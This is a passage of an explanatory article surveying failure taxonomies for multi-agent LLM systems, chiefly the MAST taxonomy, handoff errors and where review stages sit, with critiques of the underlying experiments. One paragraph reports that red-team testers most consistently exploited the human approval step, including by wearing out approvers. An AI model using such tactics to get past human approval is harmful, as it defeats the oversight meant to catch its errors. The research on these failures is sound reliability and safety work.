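# Taxonomies of failure in multi-agent LLM systems and the design of review stages

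## Multi-agent systems, failure taxonomies and review stages

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages or files. Each agent is a language model with instructions, a record of its work so far, and tools such as a file editor or a program that runs code. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* describes a loop in which the model chooses an action, a tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. For example, a coding agent might change a line, run the tests, see one fail, and change the line back.

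Developers divide work like this because a large task can outgrow one agent's context (the text the model can use at one time), and because agents working in parallel can finish sooner. The results are mixed. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with and without the ability to create helper agents. With helpers, the systems used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the word fragments that providers bill for. The change in the share of tasks solved ranged from a gain of 2.3 percentage points to a loss of 11.9, depending on the agent.

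### Orchestrators, handoffs and traces

In one of those runs, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data. Its main agent wrote the shared code, and after 17.5 minutes it assigned the tool's 22 subcommands to 20 sub-agents in a single batch. It then waited for all of them, assuming they had up to two hours. Two reported back in time. The deadline cut off the other 18, the main agent never reached its planned final tests, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests.

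The main agent here is an orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and decides when the work is done. *InconLens* (2026) describes an orchestrator that also monitors progress and can change strategy midway. Each assignment to a sub-agent is a handoff, the passing of work or information from one agent to another. The sub-agent receives a task brief, which may differ from what the user asked for.

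A trace is the full log of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a time-ordered list of pairs, (i₀, u₀), (i₁, u₁) and so on, where i is the agent active at a step and u is its action. In the simplest case, diagnosing a failed run means finding one pair, which identifies the agent that introduced the mistake and the step where it happened. Some failures have several interacting causes, so diagnosing them means finding more than one pair.

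In an assembly line, or chain, agents work in a fixed order and each passes its output to the next. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gives an example with design, code, review and test stages, no coordinator, and no way to return to an earlier stage. In a star, specialist agents exchange messages only with a central orchestrator. A hierarchy has more levels because sub-agents can create their own sub-agents; *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) puts Codex and Claude Code in this group. The arrangement affects how far a mistake can spread and which agents can notice it. A coder in a star learns what the user wants only from the orchestrator. In a hierarchy, a condition in the user's request may be rewritten several times, and could be lost, before it reaches the agent that must follow it.

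### What a failure taxonomy is for

A failure mode is a named, recurring way a run goes wrong, and a failure taxonomy is an organised list of failure modes with a definition for each. Shared names let researchers count how often each failure happens and compare systems. Engineers can also use a taxonomy before anything has gone wrong. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends working through the categories, and the safeguards suggested for each, while designing an agent. The choice of categories also affects how engineers fix a failure. They rewrite the planner's instructions if they classify a wrong result as a planning failure, but add a reviewer if they classify the same result as a checking failure.

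Some taxonomies are based on records of what went wrong. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), MAST's 14 failure modes come from expert analysis of traces. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, used bug reports instead. They collected 13,602 issues and code changes from 40 open-source projects, then read a sample of 385 in batches of 25. They gave each item descriptive labels, grouped labels that shared a cause, and organised the groups by the parts of an agent's architecture, producing 34 fault types.

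A list made this way shows how often each fault occurred in the sample; mismatched data formats, for instance, were the root cause in 28.0% of it. But the list can include only faults that somebody noticed and wrote down. When Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers about their list, 83.8% said it covered the faults they had encountered, and some wanted more on coordination between agents.

Other taxonomies start from threats, with experts working out what could go wrong, or what an attacker could do, before there are many incidents to study. Microsoft's security testers assembled their 2025 list from attacks on the company's own agents, reviews by other Microsoft teams and interviews with outside developers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, offering a foundation for analysing a particular system without claiming to be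 a full catalogue. Expert analysis can cover attacks that haven't been logged yet, but it can't show how often each failure happens, and its predictions may be wrong.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that a year of tests against deployed systems confirmed some of the predictions in the company's 2025 list, falsified others and turned up failures that nobody had anticipated. The revised list adds seven categories. Testers exploited the human approval step most consistently, using methods that included wearing out the approver. The line between predicting failures and observing them isn't sharp, since the 2025 list already drew on some real attacks. The 2026 version draws on many more.

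### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers distinguished faults, errors and failures long before LLMs. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. Many errors stay inside the system and never cause a failure.

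The origin of a failure is the step where an error enters, and its symptom is the later step where the failure becomes visible. In a multi-agent run, these two steps can be far apart. Qi and colleagues point out that errors often are not visible when they enter, and surface as failures only after passing through further interactions.

Avižienis and colleagues also recognize a kind of failure that is important for agents, in which a system complies with its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was meant to do.

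### Where a review stage can sit

A review stage is a point in a run where something checks work before the run continues. The creator is the agent that produced the work. The reviewer, also called a critic, verifier, judge or checker, is whatever checks the work and can send it back. In a self-check, the creator checks its own work in the same context. In an independent review, the reviewer differs from the creator in context, model or evidence.

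Review can start as early as the task brief, before any work begins. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a pipeline in which a reviewer checks the specification, the plan and the task list, each against its own fixed list of defects, and the user approves each document before the next stage begins. In *VReAct* (2026), which has checks at several stages, a judge model decides whether the planned steps would answer the question if they all succeeded.

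A review at a handoff checks one agent's output before another agent builds on it. *VALG* (2026), a system for research in machine-learning theory, has separate reviewers for proof sketches, whole proofs and individual proof steps. A reviewer can then catch a flaw in the approach while the proof is still only a sketch.

Reviews can also take place partway through a longer job. The pipeline in *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (2026) simulates the construction of a tunnel. A verifier checks the soil layers and the model's dimensions as soon as the geometry is ready, before the system spends time on later stages, and runs a full audit before the final calculation.

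The last place for review is before acceptance, when the creator reports that it has finished. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) separates doing the work from accepting it. An agent may propose that a task is complete, and a verifier that cannot edit anything decides whether to accept the claim.

A reviewer at any stage can pass the work, reject it or return findings. A failed check in the tunnel pipeline halts the run and reports the findings, with no automatic repair. Abdo and Brom's reviewer grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation and leaves fixes to the main agent. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the critic starts in a fresh context with the task and access to the creator's working environment. It can run its own tests there but may not change the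 work, and it returns its findings to the creator for revision.

### An invented example: the sales totals

In an invented example, the owner of an online shop asks a multi-agent system for monthly sales totals excluding refunds. In March the shop sold goods for $50,000 and later refunded $4,000 of that, so the correct total is $46,000. A planner agent writes a brief asking a coder agent to compute total sales for each month from the orders file, but omits the condition about refunds. The coder writes correct code for this brief and gets $50,000 for March. A reviewer receives the brief and the code, confirms that they match, and passes the work. The owner's report therefore overstates March sales by $4,000.

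The planner's omission is the fault, the incomplete brief is the error, and the wrong report is the failure. One could trace the fault further back, for example to an instruction that made the planner keep its briefs short. The origin is the planner's step, and the symptom is the report. The coder did its job, and so did the reviewer, given the information it had.

| Place of the review | What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can see |
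|---|---|---|
| On the task brief | The owner's request and the brief | The missing words. The planner can repair one sentence before the coder starts. |
| At the handoff to the coder | The brief alone | A clear, workable instruction, with nothing to report. |
| During the work | The brief, the unfinished code and the orders file | A refunds column that the code never reads. The reviewer might ask about it, but the brief gives no ground for a finding. |
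| Before acceptance | The brief and the finished code | Code that matches its brief. The reviewer passes it. |
| Before acceptance | The owner's request, the finished code and the totals | Refunds still in the totals. The reviewer rejects the work, and the coder has to redo it. |

Moving the reviewer earlier saves work. Whether it can recognise this particular mistake depends on whether it has the owner's own words.

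Real systems lose conditions in much the same way. In a run from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), one agent required all software containers to come from an approved private registry and labelled this a critical security constraint. The next agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older, small model, combined that output with another agent's and wrote a complete deployment file without the restriction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists this pattern as "scope distortion", in which a delegation omits, changes or broadens an inherited condition.

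### Measures

In another invented case, a reviewer checks 100 pieces of work, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are correct. It rejects 24 of them, 16 wrong and 8 correct.

Precision is the share of its rejections that are right, 16 of 24, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the wrong work it catches, 16 of 20, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. F1 stays low if either number is low. *Take It From Here* (2026) reports a real case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the full history of a software project. Its recall for relevant evidence was 0.92 and its precision only 0.23. The plain average of those is about 0.57, but the F1 score is 0.36.

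A false accept is wrong work that the reviewer passes, and a false reject is correct work that it rejects. In the invented case, the reviewer passes 4 of the 20 wrong pieces, a false accept rate of 20%, and rejects 8 of the 80 correct ones, a false reject rate of 10%. A paper's denominator matters, because the same 4 false accepts are only about 5% of the 76 pieces the reviewer passed. A blind spot is an error that a creator makes and a given reviewer consistently misses.

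A reviewer can keep false accepts low by rejecting many cases. Nguyen and Tran ran an experimental checker alongside their main verifier, with no power to block anything. It predicted that 1,526 cases were safe to proceed, and none of them was a false success. But it would have blocked 518 cases, and only 2 of those blocks were correct, a precision of 0.39%. They kept the checker in an advisory role.

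Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c). Suppose two annotators each mark a failure mode as present in 20 of 100 traces, and they agree on 84 traces. The agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so 84% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. Li and colleagues report 0.77 for their annotation of traces. Shah and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.32 when they first judged which software projects belonged in the study, and 0.83 after they settled their disagreements and tightened the criteria.

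Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of issues in existing software projects. It solved 83% of the tasks without sub-agents and 59% with them, a drop of 24 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms.

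## The view that failures come from system design: the MAST taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) attribute many failures to how developers design the system, including which roles exist, what each agent learns from the others, who may end a conversation and how the result is checked. Better models would help, but they conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures. Their view draws on research on human organisations, and they cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) for the point that skilled people in a badly structured organisation can still fail catastrophically.

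If errors enter through the system's design at many points, a single check on the finished product comes too late and covers too little. Cemri and colleagues therefore want checks at several levels, from single functions up to whether the program does what the user asked for. Their evidence is MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 failure modes that later papers routinely adopt, extend or dispute.

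### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

Six annotators worked through more than 150 traces from five systems using grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers read the material first and derive the categories from it. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate software teams. In the AppWorld system, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one everyday app, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general framework, used here for two agents solving maths problems. Traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading them. The annotators noted everything that went wrong and compared each note with earlier ones, until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure.

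Three annotators then tested the definitions on five traces at a time. In the first round their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. They rewrote, split, merged and dropped definitions until they agreed, then labeled five new traces (kappa 0.92) and five more (0.84). The paper's main agreement figure, 0.88, is the average of these last two rounds, so it covers ten traces rather than the 15 the paper reports. On two systems they had held back, OpenManus and Magentic-One, they reached a kappa of 0.79.

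So the definitions are clear to the people who wrote them, but other annotators have found the categories harder to apply. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds trained together on four categories condensed from MAST, then worked independently. Their kappa for the main category of each failure was 0.62. Picking one main category is harder than ticking every mode that applies, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

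Reading traces by hand doesn't scale, so Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples and had it label traces. Measured against the human labels, it had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.77, so it missed almost a quarter of the failures that people had marked. This comparison used only the five traces of the third round, which with 14 modes gives 70 yes-or-no judgements. The model then labelled the rest of a first collection of just over 200 traces. The final NeurIPS version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the dataset to 1,642 traces, but the public data file that *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) analysed holds 1,242.

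### The 14 modes

The table gives each mode's share of all failure labels in the first full version of the paper and in the final version. One run can have several labels, so these are not shares of runs.

| Mode | What happens | First version (200+ traces) | Final version (1,642 traces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. System design** | | **41.77%** | **44.2%** |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | The agents break a requirement of the task. | 10.98% | 11.8% |
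| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent leaves its assigned role and acts like another. | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo steps they have finished. | 17.14% | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out and an agent returns to an earlier state. | 3.33% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop. | 9.82% | 12.4% |
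| **2. Inter-agent misalignment** | | **36.94%** | **32.3%** |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no reason and loses its progress. | 2.33% | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information. | 11.65% | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The agents drift away from the task. | 7.15% | 7.4% |
| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something the others need. | 1.66% | 0.8% |
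| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it. | 0.17% | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning. | 13.98% | 13.2% |
| **3. Task verification** | | **21.30%** | **23.5%** |
| 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have met the goal. | 7.82% | 6.2% |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking. | 6.82% | 8.2% |
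| 3.3 Incorrect verification | The agents do check, but the check is inadequate. | 6.66% | 9.1% |

The list has changed more than the table shows. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, used four annotators and identified 18 modes in four categories, one of them called "organizational breakdowns". Between the two later versions, the figure for failing to ask for clarification fell by almost five points, and the figure for incorrect verification rose by over two. Much of this change probably reflects which systems and tasks were sampled. For instance, AppWorld runs tend to stop too early and OpenManus runs tend to repeat steps, so adding more of either would shift the totals.

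*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 14 percentages as the final version, to the decimal, but presents them as the distribution across its own agent's runs. A different sample is very unlikely to reproduce every figure, so this shouldn't count as a replication.

Three examples illustrate some of MAST's failure modes. In one AppWorld run, the phone app's agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the login failed repeatedly (information withholding). In an AG2 run, the assistant explained that a problem about gift ribbon couldn't be solved because the numbers were missing, but the other agent kept telling it to continue (unaware of termination conditions). Another AG2 problem gave eight quiz scores and the mean, with a ninth score forgotten. The assistant divided by ten instead of nine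 and answered 130. Neither agent checked 130 against the problem, which would have exposed the mistake (no or incomplete verification).

The table puts 44% of failures under "system design issues", but that label doesn't show that system design caused them. The category, previously called "specification issues", includes things that agents do, such as breaking a requirement or repeating a step. Cemri and colleagues list four possible causes of a broken requirement, all of which get the same label: a flawed arrangement of roles and phases, a vague user prompt, a model that misunderstood, and a model that understood and didn't comply.

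The second category, inter-agent misalignment, has a similar problem. Its most common failure mode, a mismatch between reasoning and action, happens inside a single agent. Without that mode, the category shrinks from 32.3% to 19.1% of all labels.

MAST also has no category for a model that was not capable enough for the task. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent runs, adds a category called agent capability and another for errors that spread from an earlier step. An annotator using MAST has to file a capability failure under design, coordination or verification, which biases the totals towards Cemri and colleagues' conclusion.

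MAST labels describe symptoms more than origins. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces "incorrect verification" back to five different kinds of origin.

MAST doesn't cover every kind of failure, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim that it does. They deliberately left out inefficiency, such as two agents taking ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs when one request would have done. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures from GitHub projects and research papers into 65 types. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, though MAST has finer distinctions about coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* finds that three of MAST's failure types (step repetition, conversation resets and lost history) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

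### Wordle and chess

Two programs by ChatDev illustrate the argument. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents playing a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. Asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, the agents wrote one with a small, fixed list of words. Cemri and colleagues then asked explicitly for no fixed word bank and a new random word each day. The agents wrote a fixed list again, and this version also accepted invalid input.

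Cemri and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in how the system interprets specifications. They changed only the request, which makes vagueness a poor explanation but doesn't show whether the team was badly arranged or the model failed to follow an instruction. Giving the clearer prompt to a single agent, or to ChatDev with a stronger model, would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

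The better example is the chess program, which passed every round of review but still let players make illegal moves. In the trace, the reviewer checked things such as whether the code compiled and had comments, but never compared the program with the rules of chess.

A MetaGPT run that produced a chess program went wrong in much the same way. The coder wrote the movement rules for pawns but left a comment in place of the rules for the other pieces. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each tried one legal move. A program that lets any piece move anywhere would pass tests like these, because none of them tries an illegal move.

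Cemri and colleagues often found such superficial checks in the traces they read. ChatDev has explicit review and testing phases, yet it got a third of their 30 ProgramDev tasks right, even though these were programs like tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, whose solutions are widely available online. Cemri and colleagues note that MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have dedicated verifiers, generally show fewer failures than systems without one. But the systems worked on different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of verifiers.

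The MAST paper proposes testing parts as agents write them, comparing the work with outside sources such as existing implementations, and checking that the finished program meets the user's aim as well as checking its code. It also cautions against blaming the reviewer for every failure. If an error entered earlier and the verifier missed it, the earlier error is supposed to get the label. Missing, incomplete and incorrect verification together make up 13.48% of the labels in the first version and 17.3% in the final one. Neither number is a ceiling on what better review could catch, because under this rule some failures that a good reviewer could stop are labelled under the other two headings.

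### What happened when they changed the design

If design causes the failures, changing the design while keeping the same model should reduce them. Cemri and colleagues tested this on ChatDev and AG2, with two changes to each.

The researchers first rewrote ChatDev's role prompts. In the old traces, a subordinate agent had sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered all the constraints, so the new prompts let only the superior end a conversation. The tester's new prompt required edge cases and warned against superficial ones. The second change replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence of phases with a loop, which ended when the CTO agent confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews or when it reached a maximum number of rounds.

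The AG2 experiment started with two agents solving 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school maths questions with deliberate complications. The improved prompt had a clearer structure and a section telling the assistant to verify its answer step by step. In the new arrangement, one agent solved the problem in words, another wrote code for it, and a third, the Verifier, compared their answers. Only the Verifier could end the conversation.

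| Version | ChatDev, 32 small programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 tasks) | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Improved prompts | 34.4% (11 tasks) | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New arrangement | 40.6% (13 tasks) | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's gain of 15.6 percentage points amounts to five more correct programs, and the paper gives no repeat runs for this result. Even in the most favourable case, where the new arrangement kept all eight programs that the old one got right and added five, a sign test gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce five gains and no losses, or the reverse. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming exercises, the gain was about three exercises, though a system that starts near 90% has less room to improve.

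It's also unclear what produced the gain. One part of the paper attributes the 15.6 points to an added check on high-level objectives, while the appendix describes the loop with the CTO's approval. A loop gives the programmer more attempts and uses more compute, regardless of what the reviewer contributes. Testing a version of ChatDev with the same number of extra attempts but no new check would have separated these effects. The experiment supports changing ChatDev's design but gives weak support to multi-level verification in particular.

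The AG2 results are more reliable, because Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times, and they show less benefit from a verifier. With GPT-4, the dedicated Verifier added 0.75 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.4), while the improved prompt added five. With GPT-4o, both changes gave significant gains of between four and five points (p = 0.03), so the Verifier did no better than the improved prompt. This Verifier was not very independent, because it used the same model as the other agents and read the whole discussion before judging it. The results may not apply to newer systems with a separate reviewer.

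Both new versions also told the agents to answer "None" if a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, an instruction missing from the original prompt. The ribbon problem shows that AG2's agents got stuck on such problems. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the agents a way to say that there is no answer, rather than from verification.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats these interventions as plausible within the frameworks tested, but not as recipes for other systems, which seems fair. Some later accounts are less careful. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), who include three of MAST's creators, say in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* that manual fixes such as prompt engineering can gain at most about 15.6%, while structural changes, such as an agent that keeps summarising the state of the work, can gain up to 53%. But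 in the original experiment, the 15.6-point gain came from the structural change, and prompts gained 9.4 points.

### Design or model

The data provide better evidence on this question than the interventions do. Cemri and colleagues also labelled 400 traces of ChatDev and MetaGPT running on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and the older CodeLlama (7 billion).

When both systems ran on Qwen, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop 94 times and MetaGPT's 3 times. Premature termination showed the reverse pattern, with 1 case in ChatDev and 47 in MetaGPT. Because the model was the same, these differences are hard to explain without the systems' design.

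But the model affected the total at least as much. Across all 14 modes, and assuming that the traces were split evenly, ChatDev had 801 labels with CodeLlama and 293 with Qwen, while MetaGPT had 580 and 213. Both systems had about 63% fewer labels with the better model and the same design. These models were weak by later standards, and a 7-billion-parameter model may have made many mistakes that were easy to eliminate. Still, no design change in the paper had nearly as large an effect.

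A labelled failure also doesn't necessarily make the agents fail the task. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the automatic annotator which runs had succeeded. Incorrect verification appeared in 20% of ChatDev's successes and 25% of its failures. In MetaGPT, no or incomplete verification was more common in successful runs (16.7%) than in failed ones (5.6%). They take this as a sign that poor checking is a persistent weakness that does not always make a run fail. Failure to recognise when to stop, by contrast, appeared only in failed runs.

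The percentages look like they were calculated from small groups of runs, with 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT. If so, the odd result for MetaGPT comes from two runs against one, and the "fatal" failure to recognise when to stop occurred in two runs of each system, so neither pattern deserves much weight.

A larger re-examination supports the general point. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) combined 1,048 of the MAST traces with 780 others and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. At least one such error appeared in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Agents corrected or worked around their own errors in 34.6% of cases, but another non-manager agent repaired the error in only 1.4% (42 of 3,044). Any benefit these teams got from having several agents therefore seldom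 came from agents fixing each other's mistakes.

Huang and colleagues also replayed failed runs from the point of an error, once unchanged and once with that step corrected. On multiple-choice questions, MetaGPT's replays succeeded 1% of the time unchanged and 47.2% with the correction. For Magentic-One on GAIA, a set of harder research tasks, the rates were 2.7% and 7.6%, a difference that could be chance. So on short tasks, correcting one step can make many failed runs succeed without changing how the team is organised. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and it's probably stronger than the models running the agents. Part of the gain may come from a better model doing one of the task's few steps.

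### What changed with newer models

Most of the data in MAST come from GPT-4o, Claude 3 and other models of that period. If Cemri and colleagues are right, the failures should persist as models improve. The evidence on this from several 2026 studies is mixed.

Sebin and colleagues applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, in which an agent diagnoses outages in cloud software. Jha and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, report how often incorrect verification appeared in what seem to be the same runs.

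| Model | Mean recall of the true causes | Modes per failed run | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

The strongest model had about half as many kinds of failure per failed run as the weakest. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs and Gemini-3-Flash in none, and the mismatch between reasoning and action fell from 94% to 31%. Lost history belongs to MAST's design category, yet here a better model removed it, which counts against the strong form of the conjecture. These runs also used only one agent. If a single agent shows most of the modes on the list, those modes can't depend on how several agents are organised.

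Incorrect verification survived, as the conjecture predicts. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure and advise developers to require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may declare itself finished. The advice is sensible, but the link to failure is partly built into the definition, since an agent that checks its diagnosis and then submits a wrong one has almost necessarily verified incorrectly. The article also classifies this mode as a fatal flaw in one passage and a recoverable one in another.

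Training models specifically to collaborate has reduced failures modestly. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), researchers trained three small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) to share and use information in conversation. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with a verification or termination failure fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The results don't establish how such training would affect large models.

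*OrchestraBench* (2026) reports failures that persisted in stronger models. The experiment planted five faults in the prompts of a chain of arithmetic steps and ran the chain on three Claude models of different strength, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three recovered from every failed tool call but never from a polluted context or an action taken too early. The paper calls its five faults MAST modes, although they aren't among MAST's 14. Even a perfect model would fail if the fault stayed in the prompt and the agent had no other source for the right value. The result therefore shows that some failures need a repair outside the model, but not how often they occur in real systems.

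*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* provides the cleanest test of design because So, Jang and Kim (2026) changed one thing at a time. They used the open model GPT-oss-20B to study systems in which an algorithm learns the agents' roles and connections from examples. Replacing the roles with ones learned on other subjects, while keeping the connections, lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, by 8.6 to 18.6 points. Accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.8 points when they swapped the connections and kept the roles. With the model held constant, the division of roles in these systems therefore mattered much more than who talked to whom.

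They also used a larger model to label 100 logs with MAST. Six failure modes involving roles and connections made up 59.1% of the errors. In one case, an agent built to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation. In another, a validator ignored the answer it received and solved the problem from scratch. The final answer was sometimes right anyway because one agent could handle the question alone, and in those cases a correct answer can't show whether the review stage worked.

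In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) return to Magentic-One, one of the systems in the original dataset, using Gemini 3 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheaper model working alone at low reasoning effort solved 18% of the tasks, and the stronger one at high effort solved 62%. This 44-point difference is almost three times the gain that ChatDev got from its new arrangement, on a different set of tasks. When the cheaper model did the work and could consult the stronger one at well-chosen moments, it solved 48% at about half the stronger model's cost, so the change in design recovered most of the gain from switching to the stronger model.

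Sowietzki and colleagues then applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs. Incorrect verification was again one of the two dominant failure modes. The other was ignoring another agent's input, which had made up less than 2% of the labels in either version of MAST. Adding the advisor introduced failures between agents, since advice helps only if the agent receiving it acts on it.

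## The view that failures travel through messages between agents

Cemri and colleagues label whole runs, while other researchers label single messages or exchanges because an error often does little harm until another agent builds on it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, treat every handoff as a possible point of failure. The receiving agent often has no reason to doubt a message, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the agent may invent a detail the message leaves out. Several agents may rely on that invention before a reviewer sees the finished work, so on this view checks belong between agents as well as at the end.

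### Four errors at the handoff

Annotators working with Lin and colleagues reviewed 824 logs message by message. Their agreement was high (0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators). They sorted the errors into four types.

A data gap (29.1% of the errors) is a missing detail that the next agent needs. For example, one agent planned a function that turns a string into a palindrome but left out a check for an empty string. Given an empty string, the program would have crashed when it tried to read the first character.

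Referential drift (27.3%) occurs when a name or symbol stops referring to the same thing. In a puzzle about an egg hunt, Tank found 20 fewer eggs in the second round than in the first. The agent that wrote the equations confused Tank with another player, Emma, and subtracted the 20 from her first-round total. Its equations give 200 eggs for the other hunters, but the correct answer is 220.

Signal corruption (36.8%) occurs when an agent passes on a wrong value, unit or structure as fact. In one problem, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book, so it reported 50 unread pages instead of 60.

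In a capability gap (6.8%), an agent is given work that doesn't suit its role or tools. For example, a "maths analyst" that had to supply a function for summing even squares sent a general description of the idea instead of code.

These shares add up to 100%, so they only break down the errors found at handoffs and don't measure how many failures start there. The examples also mix communication errors with errors an agent made by itself. In the book problem, the agent misread the question and then passed the mistake on in its message. Calling this a handoff error helps in deciding where to put a reviewer, but it's weak evidence that communication went wrong.

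### Asking before the message goes on

AgentAsk is also the name of a tool in which a small model reads each message, along with the user's question and some recent context, and decides whether to ask one of the agents a short question. In the book problem, it asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer.

Lin and colleagues added the tool to four existing systems running on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on maths, coding and general knowledge. Average scores rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. With GPT-5 asking the questions, they rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, and the 4.69% gain in the abstract comes from this version. The small model added less than 10% to costs but up to 19% to running time, which exceeds the 10% maximum stated in the abstract.

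After one question, no further question seemed necessary for 82.5% of data gaps and 75.4% of corrupted signals, but for only 58.3% of referential drift and 49.5% of capability gaps. The answer could still be wrong even when no further question seemed necessary.

It's less clear why the tool works. Asking whether the quarter refers to the remainder nearly reveals the answer, so the clarifier is partly solving the problem again. When GPT-4o-mini asked the questions, the average gain was only about one point in the three systems with detailed results. The small model gained half a point or less from learning to imitate a stronger model's questions, and most of its improvement came from further training that also rewarded correct final answers. Asking too often can also lower scores and add delay. Without a training penalty for repeated questions, one system's score on coding exercises fell from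 83.6% to 81.3%, and the added delay rose from 3% to 18%.

These comparisons support checking at handoffs, but they don't show that it works better than an equally good final check, because none of them tests the same clarifier at the end of a run.

### Failures that develop during a debate

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that develop over several exchanges. In most runs, agents first answered a question independently, then saw each other's answers, reasons and confidence scores and could revise. The debate continued until they agreed, for at most five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

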